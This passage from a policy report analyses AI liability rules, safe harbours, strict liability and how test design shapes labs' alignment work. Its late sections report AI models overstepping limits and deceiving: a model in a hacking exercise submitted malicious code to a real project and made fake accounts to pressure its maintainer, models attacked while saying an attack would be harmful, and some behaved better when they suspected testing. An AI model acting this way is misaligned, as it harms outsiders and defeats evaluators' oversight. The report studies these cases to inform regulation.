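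A presumption falls between the last two options. Texas, for instance, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk. The injured person can overturn this presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government. These exceptions address the main dangers of a compliance defence, but they put the burden of proof on the injured person, who knows less than the lab or the regulator about how the model was trained and tested.

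Each option can apply to deployers as well as labs. A legislature that stops requiring hospitals to test a model can still let patients sue them. If it thinks it unfair to make a hospital pay for a flaw that only the lab could have found, it can let the patient claim from the lab instead. In Tsoy's model, that change need not reduce safety investment, but leaving the loss with the patient would.

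### The European rule from 9 December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) imposes strict liability for defective products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so a lab may have to pay if a flaw in its model makes a vendor's product defective. The lab can avoid liability if the defect came from the vendor's design or instructions.

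Passing an official test does not block a claim. Courts must consider safety requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, but a product can meet them and still be defective. If a product violates a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that the product is defective, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. Courts still have to decide which of the AI Act's duties count as such requirements.

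A manufacturer has a defence if the defect exists because the product complied with the law. This defence covers a company that a rule forced to build something unsafe, but it should not cover a lab that merely met a minimum standard it was free to exceed.

Another defence applies if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may exclude it in some cases. This defence depends on what the most advanced knowledge could have revealed. A lab might cite a clean official assessment as evidence that its model's flaw was undiscoverable, but its position would be weak if the test was easy and a harder one existed.

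The directive also makes it harder for a company to escape liability just because its product is complicated. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Contracts cannot take away the injured person's rights, though the lab and the vendor can generally agree on how to divide the cost.

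Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not used solely for business, and loss of private data. The travel agency's customer who loses money on a cancelled booking would have to rely on other law.

For the harms it covers, the directive keeps a lab liable for faults that an official test misses. It does not solve the judgment-proof problem. A lab that an accident would bankrupt also gains less from being careful under strict liability than under a negligence rule, where care would protect it from liability. No court has yet applied the directive to a frontier model, so its effect on alignment work is unknown.

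## Writing or judging a safe harbour for AI developers

A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if the company meets stated conditions. Passing an official test is one possible condition, but some bills require only that a lab publish documents about its model. Whoever drafts or judges a safe harbour has to decide whom it protects, from which claims, and on what condition, as well as how strong the protection is and how a lab can lose it. Each choice affects whether the lab still has a reason to do more than the condition requires.

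### The proposals and their fate

The RISE Act (*S. 2081*, 2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would make AI developers immune from civil liability for errors that occur when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish a model specification and a model card, which is a technical document on training data, evaluations, limitations and safeguards. They would also have to tell professionals about known failure modes. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill in June 2025 with a start date of 1 December 2025. Congress has not passed it, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027.

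Illinois's SB 3444 would limit lawsuits over catastrophic "critical harms" against AI labs that publish safety and transparency reports and did not act intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). OpenAI backed the bill, arguing that it addressed the most serious risks without keeping the technology from people and businesses. The company also warned against a patchwork of state rules. The bill would become inactive if Congress passed overlapping legislation.

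California's SB 813 would have protected companies that chose to have an IVO certify them. The bill stalled in 2025. Axios' *Bill spotlight* reported that the bill's main backer, the nonprofit Fathom, planned a refined version for 2026 and expected similar bills in two other states.

By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's model legislation, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, however careful they had been.

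| Proposal | Harm covered | What the lab must do | What the lab gets | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Errors in professional services | Publish documents and keep them current | Immunity, except for recklessness or wilful misconduct | Not passed; lapses in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction | Publish safety and transparency reports | Limited liability, except for intentional or reckless conduct | Apparently not enacted; Illinois passed SB 315, which requires audits |
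| California SB 813 | Harm in a certified risk area, such as children's safety | Obtain an IVO's certificate | Protection from some legal risk | Stalled in 2025; backers planned a new version |
| Strict liability model bill | 100 or more deaths, 500 or more serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Nothing earns protection | No protection | Published as a template in July 2026 |

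### Whom the law protects

If a law shields only the lab, injured people have to seek compensation from the deployer. The RISE Act does this deliberately. Its findings state that professionals have a duty to understand the tools they use and need clear information to do so. The best argument for the bill is that the lab can still profit from extra safety work, because a hospital that pays for an AI assistant's mistakes should be willing to pay more for a model that makes fewer of them. The bill's disclosure rules could strengthen that incentive by helping the hospital compare models.

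The act leaves a gap when the doctor did nothing wrong. If any reasonable doctor would have trusted the assistant, the patient may be unable to recover damages from the doctor, and the act bars a claim against the lab. The patient then bears the loss, and neither the doctor nor the lab has a financial reason to prevent similar harm. A drafter can narrow this gap by protecting the lab only where the patient can recover damages from someone else.

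SB 813 would have allowed certification of applications as well as models, so a lab and a vendor could both have been protected against the same claim. If a legislature also protected hospitals for using certified products, no party would be left with a reason to look beyond the certificate.

### Which claims the protection covers

A safe harbour does the least damage when it covers only the harms that its condition addresses. For example, a certificate for children's safety should not protect a lab from a claim over a missed heart attack. SB 813 was sensible in this respect because companies would seek certification for a particular risk area.

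The RISE Act would base a lab's immunity on who uses its model rather than on how risky the use is. It would cover use by a hospital's doctor but probably not by a travel agency's chatbot, since a booking clerk is not a learned professional. The lab could therefore be immune for a fault in the hospital but not for the same fault at the travel agency. A lab that earned most of its money in medicine and law would lose much of its reason to fix the fault, while a lab with mainly retail customers would still have that reason.

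SB 3444's safe harbour would apply only to accidents above the bill's thresholds. A lab would face ordinary lawsuits over an accident that seriously injured 99 people, but the safe harbour could cover one that seriously injured 100. The bill would therefore weaken a lab's financial reason to keep a bad accident from getting worse.

SB 3444's threshold for property damage is $1 billion, which a large lab could pay in full. For harms between that level and the lab's total assets, liability is an effective incentive, and the bill would remove it. Supporters can reply that no lab could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster anyway, but that applies only to harms larger than the lab's assets.

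### What the lab has to do

A safe harbour that requires documents rewards a lab for writing them. If the protection is complete and the lab would have to write the documents anyway, the safe harbour gives it no added reason to improve the model. Illinois's SB 3444 comes close to this, because California's SB 53 already requires similar documents from the largest developers, who would have to do almost nothing extra to qualify for the Illinois protection.

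The RISE Act's condition is more demanding. A developer may redact the model specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. The model card must be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers. One lab with an unusually thorough card could therefore push the others to catch up, but the labs can also meet this standard if they all publish thin cards.

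Honest disclosure can still make a product safer. If a hospital reads that a model often misses unusual heart attacks, it can keep the model out of triage. However, the lab can satisfy the act by listing a fault without fixing it, and long lists of warnings may do more to protect the lab than to inform a busy doctor.

A verifier can require changes to the model itself before certifying a lab. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios that certified companies would meet a heightened standard of care, with less risk than the industry norm. If so, the offer of a safe harbour could lead labs to do safety work they would otherwise skip. The benefit depends on the verifier setting the standard above what labs already do and raising it as they improve. If protection is complete, a lab has no further legal reason to improve once it is certified.

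An outcome-based condition depends on whether harm occurs, and it has the strengths and weaknesses that Shavell found in liability generally. It suits alignment work because it rewards precautions that no verifier has thought of, but it still works only if victims can trace the harm and the lab can pay.

### Complete protection or a presumption

Whether a safe harbour grants immunity or a rebuttable presumption affects what outsiders learn as well as who pays. A court can dismiss a claim against an immune lab before the injured person has seen any internal documents. If the lab has only a presumption in its favour, the case is more likely to reach discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. A lab that expects this has a reason to act on bad internal test results rather than just file them.

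Immunity can be slow to establish, though. Under the RISE Act, the parties could argue at length over whether a lab's model card was as rigorous as those of its peers. A certificate is easier to prove, which makes it more valuable to the lab and harder for the injured person to challenge.

SB 813's backers had not settled this point either. Freedman said the refined version would change the type of legal protection. This choice matters more for alignment work than most of the bill's other details.

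A legislature can also limit the damages a lab pays rather than exempt it from liability. Connecticut, for example, protects companies with a recognised cybersecurity programme from punitive damages, which are meant to punish serious misconduct rather than compensate victims. Victims can still recover their actual losses. Companies have less reason to join a safe harbour like this than one offering full exemption, but they keep most of their reason to prevent harm.

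### How a lab forfeits protection

Both the RISE Act and SB 3444 withdraw protection from reckless developers. Recklessness generally means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. Inadequate alignment work will more often be negligent than reckless, so a lab that ran too few tests or misread the results would usually keep its protection.

A duty to disclose only the faults a developer discovers can give it a reason not to look for them. The RISE Act requires a developer to update its documents within 30 days of discovering a new and material failure mode, so a lab that never looks for failure modes has nothing to update. A drafter could correct this by requiring a minimum amount of testing, or by extending the duty to faults that a competent lab should have discovered.

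The same 30 days apply after the release of a new version, so doctors could use a new model for a month while the documents describe the old one. That is a long time for products that labs replace every few months. A lab that updates the documents late loses its immunity only if the delay causes harm after the deadline. The bill still allows claims for fraud and knowing misrepresentation, which gives labs a reason not to lie in the documents.

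A certificate needs different forfeiture rules. The law should end a lab's protection if the lab changes the model after certification or hides a bad result from the verifier. It should also let the injured person prove the deception in court. Otherwise the lab's incentive to be honest depends on how often the verifier catches it.

### Strict liability instead of a safe harbour

The Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the evidence about design and training is inside the lab. Its bill would therefore treat frontier AI like blasting or handling toxic chemicals, which already carry strict liability. The bill would cover general-purpose models that are trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and are capable of causing catastrophic harm. A lab could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own.

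The bill exempts deployers from this new liability but leaves existing claims against them in place. It also voids contracts that make other companies cover a frontier developer's losses. The institute says labs use such contracts to shift responsibility onto small businesses that cannot test or repair the model. Without this clause, a lab could remain legally liable but have its customers pay.

The bill counts harm per event or over any 12-month period, whereas the FRONTIER Act counts it per incident. If one model's errors caused 100 deaths across many hospitals in a year, the total could make the lab strictly liable, even though no single error was a catastrophe. The lab would then have a reason to track rare errors across all its customers, which no individual hospital can do.

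A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, would remain strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by versions that others have modified. The rule gives the lab a strong reason to make its safeguards hard to remove. It also makes the lab liable for changes it cannot stop, so some labs would probably not publish weights at all.

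A lab that is strictly liable may still be unable to pay. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a LessWrong post on an earlier California bill, says a crucial question is whether labs are likely to have several accidents they can afford before one they can't. If so, labs will learn from paying for the smaller accidents, but the threat of damages will have had much less effect if the largest catastrophe comes first.

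Opponents of strict liability can also point out that it raises the cost of useful products, including those of careful labs. The institute's bill limits this effect by applying only above a high threshold. Below the threshold, victims would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

### What the administration and Congress say about waivers

On 21 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the Trump administration would not take over responsibility from AI companies. "These labs need to take responsibility for themselves," he said (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He also said that OpenAI's management was responsible when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

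Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, prefer existing liability law to new rules. On 9 October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, or face unspecified consequences. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found that legal experts doubted whether current law was strong enough. Few precedents establish how careful a lab must be, or how to divide responsibility between a lab and a deployer whose instructions shaped the model's behaviour.

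This uncertainty weakens the administration's argument. Refusing a safe harbour preserves an incentive only if injured people have a realistic chance of winning, because a lab that expects nearly every claim to fail has little to fear either way.

*White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent that cites an unnamed official, reports that in mid-November the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability, meaning penalties from agencies, for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. As described, the advice would not stop an injured person from suing, so it does not contradict what Bessent said. It might even make lawsuits easier if the reports became public, though the post does not say whether they would.

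In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that complying with a federal AI law should not give developers immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability under state law. OpenAI took a different position on SB 3444, so it is misleading to describe the labs as wanting the same thing on this question.

Anthropic's position came under scrutiny on 16 October, when *Politico* published a confidential draft bill the company had been circulating in Congress. The draft required outside evaluation of labs but set no licensing standards for the evaluators. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's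 control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The draft would also have displaced state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) noted that the draft went further than the FRONTIER Act by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. When considering a federal request to block a model, the court would have to weigh the harm that blocking it might do to the lab and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from *not* blocking it.

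The draft was less generous to labs on liability than its critics' tone might suggest. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that it preserved state common law, the rules that courts develop case by case, and that its risk threshold did not free companies from liability. Injured people could thus still claim damages for negligence, even where a state court could not stop the model. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cimino's response in full in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and finds it inadequate.

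In that assurance, Cimino mentioned only common law. If a state enacted the strict liability bill, a lab might therefore argue that the federal law displaced it. Anthropic's June framework would protect both statutory and common-law claims, and a drafter who wants to preserve liability should name both.

Cimino called the draft's preemption clause "not precise enough" and promised to revise it to make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also welcomed discussion of the risk threshold and said the standard for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody could ever use the power. In November Amodei published a separate set of principles for legislation.

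The new Congress is more likely to extend liability than to waive it. Democrats won both chambers in November and plan bills on independent testing and consumer protection, and possibly on when AI companies are responsible for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The report identified no specific bill, but a House Democrat had released draft legislation in October to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, Law360 reported. Any such bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

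### What older safe harbours can teach

Several American laws resemble the proposed safe harbours for AI developers. They show how legislatures have written such protection, but there is almost no evidence of how it affects safety.

The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998 protects companies that supply raw materials and parts for medical implants. It arose partly from the failure of jaw implants that a small company, Vitek, made with DuPont's Teflon. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had earned only a few cents per implant. DuPont and other suppliers then restricted sales to implant makers.

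In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others, while the suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly. Making suppliers liable can therefore hold back the businesses that depend on them. The estimate measures the effect of the lawsuits, not of the 1998 act, and patents do not show whether implants became safer.

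Under the act, a supplier is generally immune unless it also made or sold the implant, or its material failed to meet the buyer's specifications. After a judgment, a court can bring a negligent supplier back into the case, for example if the patient is unlikely to recover in full from the remaining defendants. An AI law could borrow this rule, so that a deployer pays first but the lab remains responsible if the deployer goes bankrupt.

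The comparison between DuPont and a frontier lab is otherwise weak. DuPont could abandon implants at little cost, but labs make their money by selling access to models. A lab might still withdraw from medicine, but it is unlikely to withdraw from business customers altogether. An implant maker can also specify a polymer's strength and purity and test each delivery. A hospital cannot specify a well-aligned model as exactly, so "met the buyer's specifications" would be a much easier condition for a lab to meet than for DuPont.

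Under Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018, a company sued over a data breach can defend itself against claims that it failed to take reasonable security measures by showing that it had a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. The programme can be simpler for a small company with less sensitive data. When the framework changes, the company has a year to update its programme. If an AI law worked the same way, its conditions could be updated without new legislation, but labs would have a strong interest in influencing whoever writes the framework.

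Utah's 2021 version removes the defence if a company knew of a threat, failed to act in reasonable time and suffered a breach as a result. This is stricter than an exception for recklessness, though it too covers only threats the company knew about.

No study appears to have measured whether these laws reduced breaches. Measuring this would be hard because companies do not register for the protection and may not reveal that they qualify until someone sues them. So that its effect can be measured, an AI safe harbour should require labs to register and require records of incidents at both protected and unprotected labs.

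The SAFETY Act of 2002 comes closest to offering legal protection in return for official certification. It limits the liability of companies whose anti-terrorism products the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has approved. The seller's liability for a "designated" product is capped, and the seller must carry insurance up to the cap. A "certified" product passes a stricter review, and its seller is presumed immune unless a claimant shows fraud or wilful misconduct in the information given to DHS. Claimants can sue only the seller, so the law also protects buyers of approved products.

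The insurance requirement is useful for AI because it ensures that some money is available for victims. But once a lab holds a certificate, its liability barely depends on how well the product works. Buyers are protected from liability too, so they have little legal reason to prefer a product that does better than the certificate requires.

DHS has approved roughly a thousand products and services under the SAFETY Act. The law's liability limits apply only if the Secretary of Homeland Security declares an act of terrorism, and apparently no attack has yet triggered them. After the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, the hotel company MGM argued that the law protected it because it had used an approved security contractor. MGM later agreed to a settlement of up to $800 million, and no court decided the question. The approvals are evidence that companies value the protection, but not that it made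 anyone safer.

### One lab under three conditions

A simple calculation shows how the conditions compare. Suppose a lab has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident and can pay for all of it. Under ordinary law, courts would make it pay one time in five. The lab can choose among three safety programmes:

- **Tested fixes** cost $4 million a year and lower the chance of an accident by 0.3 percentage points. A verifier would check for them.
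- **Untested alignment work** has the same cost and effect, but the verifier has no test for it.
- **Further research** costs $10 million and lowers the chance by another 0.2 points. The verifier has no test for this either.

Each of the first two programmes prevents $30 million of expected harm a year, and the third prevents $20 million, so all three are worth funding from society's point of view. Under ordinary law, each of the first two saves the lab only $6 million and the third saves it only $4 million, so the lab funds only the first two.

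Publishing documents and applying for a certificate each cost $1 million a year. The disclosure-based rule gives the lab complete protection in return for publishing the documents. The certificate-based rule gives complete protection in return for making the tested fixes or, in a weaker version, a presumption that lowers the lab's chance of paying from 20% to 15%. Under the outcome-based rule, the lab is strictly liable but pays only 80% of the time, because some victims still cannot prove that the model caused the harm. These percentages are illustrative. The last column shows the result for a lab that faces the same risk but has only $2 billion.

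| Rule | Programmes the large lab funds | Its expected yearly cost | Yearly chance of an accident, large lab | Yearly chance, $2 billion lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | Tested fixes, untested work | $16 million | 0.4% | 1% |
| Disclosure, complete protection | None | $1 million | 1% | 1% |
| Certificate, complete protection | Tested fixes | $5 million | 0.7% | 1% |
| Certificate, presumption | Tested fixes, untested work | $15 million | 0.4% | 1% |
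| Outcome, strict liability | All three | $34 million | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Mandatory test, ordinary liability | Tested fixes, untested work | $17 million | 0.4% | 0.7% |

The disclosure rule costs the large lab the least and is the worst for safety. The calculation doesn't include any help the rule's documents might give deployers in avoiding dangerous uses. Those documents would have to reduce the chance of an accident by 0.6 percentage points on their own for the rule to be as safe as ordinary liability.

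The presumption works here because it is weak. If it lowered the lab's chance of paying below about 13%, the lab would stop the untested work, because that work would then save the lab less than the $4 million it costs.

The smaller lab does not apply for a certificate under either version. It can lose only $2 billion, so its expected liability is $4 million a year, less than the $5 million it would spend on the fixes and the application. A voluntary safe harbour attracts only labs with enough liability to escape. Strict liability does better, but even that would not lead a lab with less than about $1.7 billion to fund any of the programmes, so the law has to require the test for such labs.

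Whether a certificate with complete protection improves safety depends on how often the large lab would otherwise have to pay:

- **Below 5%**, the lab does not apply, and the safe harbour changes nothing.
- **Between 5% and about 13%**, the lab applies and makes fixes that it would otherwise have skipped. The chance of an accident falls from 1% to 0.7%.
- **Above about 13%**, the lab would have funded both the tested and the untested work anyway. The certificate lets it drop the untested work, and the chance of an accident rises from 0.4% to 0.7%.

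Nobody knows where frontier labs stand on this scale, because courts have decided so few cases. A legislature that offers complete protection now is guessing that liability is in the middle range, and that guess could become wrong as courts make it easier for victims to win. It can avoid guessing by making the test mandatory and leaving liability unchanged. In the example, the large lab then keeps doing the untested work, and the smaller one at least makes the tested fixes.

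## Setting the level of the test and checking that alignment work responds

If the pass mark for a mandatory test is too low, labs may do less alignment work than before, and if it is too high, they may put their effort into getting round the test. A legislature needs a way to check afterwards what labs did, since a rising pass rate can come from safer models or from better preparation for the test.

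### A baseline below, slightly above or far above what labs already do

Take a lab that chooses an amount of safety effort, e. Buyers, courts and the press together reward it with 10 for each unit, the effort costs e², and the model earns 20 regardless. The lab's payoff is

20 + 10e − e²

With no rule the lab chooses e = 5, because beyond that point extra effort costs more than it brings in.

A baseline of 3 requires nothing new of this lab, but it can still reduce the lab's effort if buyers take a pass as proof that the model is safe enough and care less about anything better. Suppose the reward for each unit above the baseline drops from 10 to 4. The lab then cuts its effort by 40%, to 3, because extra effort at that level already costs it 6 per unit.

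In general, if B is the baseline and w is the reward for each unit above it, the lab chooses the larger of B and w/2. It therefore aims only for the minimum when w/2 is no greater than B. Laufer and colleagues' proof that a floor that applies only to the lab never backfires does not rule this out, because customers in their model see and keep paying for every unit of safety.

| Baseline | Lab's effort if the reward stays at 10 | Lab's effort if extra units earn only 4 | Lab's payoff if the reward stays at 10 |
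|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 45 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 44.75 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 29 |
| 12 | Leaves the market | Leaves the market | 0 |

A baseline of 5.5, slightly above current practice, raises the lab's effort and costs it almost nothing. It also works if buyers stop caring about anything beyond a pass. The gain is small, though, so such a baseline is worth having mainly if the regulator raises it regularly.

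If the test is set at 9, far above current practice, compliance costs the lab 16. The lab then has an incentive to find cheaper ways to pass than doing the real work, such as training for the test or lobbying to weaken it. Above about 11.7, the lab would lose money and withdraw. A legislature might accept that for catastrophic risks, where it may prefer no model to an unsafe one, but only if labs have no cheap way to pass.

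Real labs start from different levels. A baseline of 5.5 is far above what a lab at 2 does and well below what a rival at 8 does. The most careful lab therefore has the most room to cut back if buyers come to treat every pass as equal.

Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California state law still sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

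### Keeping the baseline moving

A baseline set slightly above current practice will soon fall below it if labs improve and the law doesn't change. SB 53's mechanism for keeping up is weak because California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, and only the legislature can adopt them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions directly. Labs release models much more often than once a year, but new Californian laws ordinarily don't take effect until the following January. Faster routes include a two-thirds vote or emergency powers.

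California is now considering recommendations, announced in November and described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), that would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The simplest way to keep such standards current is to put the purpose and the procedure in the statute and have an agency reset the pass mark at fixed intervals.

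California has also enacted SB 813, the IVO bill that stalled in 2025, but with less protection for labs than its first backers sought. According to Moses, labs may choose whether to undergo an audit, and a court may treat the audit as relevant to liability but not as conclusive. The criteria for designating IVOs, due by 1 May 2027, will show whether the state intends to update what verifiers look for or leave that to the verifiers.

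If an agency raises a lab's mark next year because the lab did well this year, the lab has a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The agency can weaken it by basing each lab's mark on the other labs' results, or by announcing a schedule of increases in advance. With so few labs, however, all of them might hold back together. Tying part of the mark to what a model can do would help. A model able to work unsupervised for a day would then face longer tests than one that answers single questions.

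### When only part of the work counts

Labs do many kinds of safety work, which this report has so far treated as one quantity. Any test measures only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who rewards an employee for one task and cannot measure another. The employee receives fixed pay plus a bonus for measured performance, and chooses how to divide effort between the tasks. If the tasks compete for the same time, a bigger bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the other.

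Their opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and teach only the basic skills in the exam. The economists showed that a fixed wage can be better than performance pay, even when part of the work is easy to measure.

Suppose a lab has 100 alignment researchers. Some do work the official test measures, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The rest do work the test doesn't measure, such as finding out why the model sometimes deceives its users. The safety gained from each kind of work is the square root of the number of people doing it, so the tenth researcher adds less than the first.

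| Researchers on measured work | Researchers on unmeasured work | Test score | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 60 | 40 | 7.75 | 14.07 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.49 | 12.65 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

If the law rewards every improvement in the score, the lab moves everyone to measured work. The score rises by 41%, but total safety falls by 29%. The lab would need 200 researchers to restore total safety to its original level through measured work alone.

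A pass mark of 7.75 does much less damage. The lab moves ten people and has no reason to move more, so total safety barely changes. Whether the other 40 keep doing unmeasured work depends on other incentives, including liability, and on the convictions of the staff. The harm also shrinks if the lab can hire new people for the measured work, or if that work produces knowledge that the people doing unmeasured work can use.

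Besides weaker bonuses, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that an employer can restrict the activities that compete with the unmeasured task, or give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. A regulator could apply the second remedy by requiring a lab to keep a research team with its own staff and computing budget, whose managers are not responsible for the official score. This remedy is weaker here than inside a company, because a regulator can't supervise a lab's staff as an employer can, and the lab might give the protected team its least useful projects.

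### Cars that passed in the laboratory

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test. The software checked clues such as steering wheel position and speed, and ran the pollution controls fully only when these matched the test. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference between test and road emissions by measuring the cars on ordinary roads. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of selling cars that emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

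Carmakers also gamed tests legally. Europe's old carbon dioxide test left them many choices, such as which tyres to fit and how fully to charge the battery beforehand. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars' real emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9% in 2001 and about 42% in 2015, so much of the official improvement over those years did not occur in real driving.

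Legal gaming is probably the more useful warning for AI, because penalties for fraud do not apply to it. A model may also learn to recognise a test without anyone at the lab intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately. A law that punishes only deliberate deception would not cover this either. Europe responded to the gaming of emissions tests by adding a test on the road from 2017.

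### What alignment tests can and cannot show

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, accidentally tested one under real-world conditions. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise against a simulated network, with a connection to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve the change. AISI (2026) concluded that no real-world harm resulted.

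To find out why the model attacked, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode without internet access. A model on a long task works partly from a written summary of what it has already done. The researchers added evidence to that summary that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it whether an attack would do harm.

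After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every observed run, even after 16 edits. With an added section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked when, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depended on the question. Only three models showed a clear gap when the question was just whether the maintainer was real.

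A model can therefore pass a test made of questions but fail a test of conduct. This is an example of the multitask problem, since a lab could train a model to give the right answers without changing what it does ten hours into a difficult task. An official test should include long tasks and score what the model does during them.

Tests of conduct have their own weakness, because a model may behave better when it suspects that its alignment is being evaluated. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did not attack in these runs, but Järviniemi and colleagues think such suspicion may explain part of the improvement. AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models behaved better because of better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay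 because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

Suppose 20% of new models have a serious fault, sound models always pass, and the test catches 90% of faulty models that do not recognise it. If no model recognises the test, only 2.4% of those that pass are faulty. If half the faulty models recognise it and behave well while it runs, the share rises to 12%. If they all do, the share is 20%, the same as before testing, so the regulator learns nothing from a pass.

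Bad behaviour in a test is better evidence about a model's alignment than good behaviour. A model that attacks in a simulation has a fault that the lab can study and try to repair, even if the model said the situation was simulated. Mythos 5 often said that real people were simulated, on invalid grounds. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file for AI coding tools, which many human programmers also use. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat attacks in apparent simulations as important evidence of an alignment failure.

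A regulator also needs a rule for models that it cannot test properly. If GPT-6 Astra's exclusion counted as "no fault found", labs would benefit from building models that recognise tests. If a result is inconclusive, the lab should have to produce other evidence instead of receiving a pass.

### Requirements on results, on process and on the lab's argument

A law can require **results**, such as a model attacking outsiders in none of 100 simulated scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues have built 100 scenarios for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on. A results requirement is clear and hard to satisfy with paperwork. But even if no model recognised the test, a perfect score in 100 runs would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million similar tasks. A results requirement also gives labs the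 strongest reason to neglect whatever the scenarios leave out.

**Process** requirements say what a lab must do, such as write a safety framework and follow it. US states have chosen this approach. CSIS sees a consensus forming around published frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described SB 53's requirements as flexible, so companies can fill them in as they establish best practices. This flexibility keeps the law from going out of date, but an inspector can check a lab's documents more easily than the work behind them.

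The law can instead make the lab **argue that its model is safe enough** for a particular use, and have an expert assessor accept or reject the argument. Engineers call this a safety case. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil platform operators after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. A lab may cite any relevant evidence, so research that no standard test measures can help it pass. In principle, this makes the safety case the best of these approaches for alignment work. How well it works depends heavily on the assessor, because the lab chooses the evidence and knows where the weak points are. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this approach by requiring an IVO to judge whether a lab's mitigations are adequate.

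The requirements can be combined. An assessor could fail any model that shows a serious fault in a test, whatever its lab argues, and still require a convincing safety case for a model that shows none. Process rules would then serve mainly to preserve the records the assessor needs.

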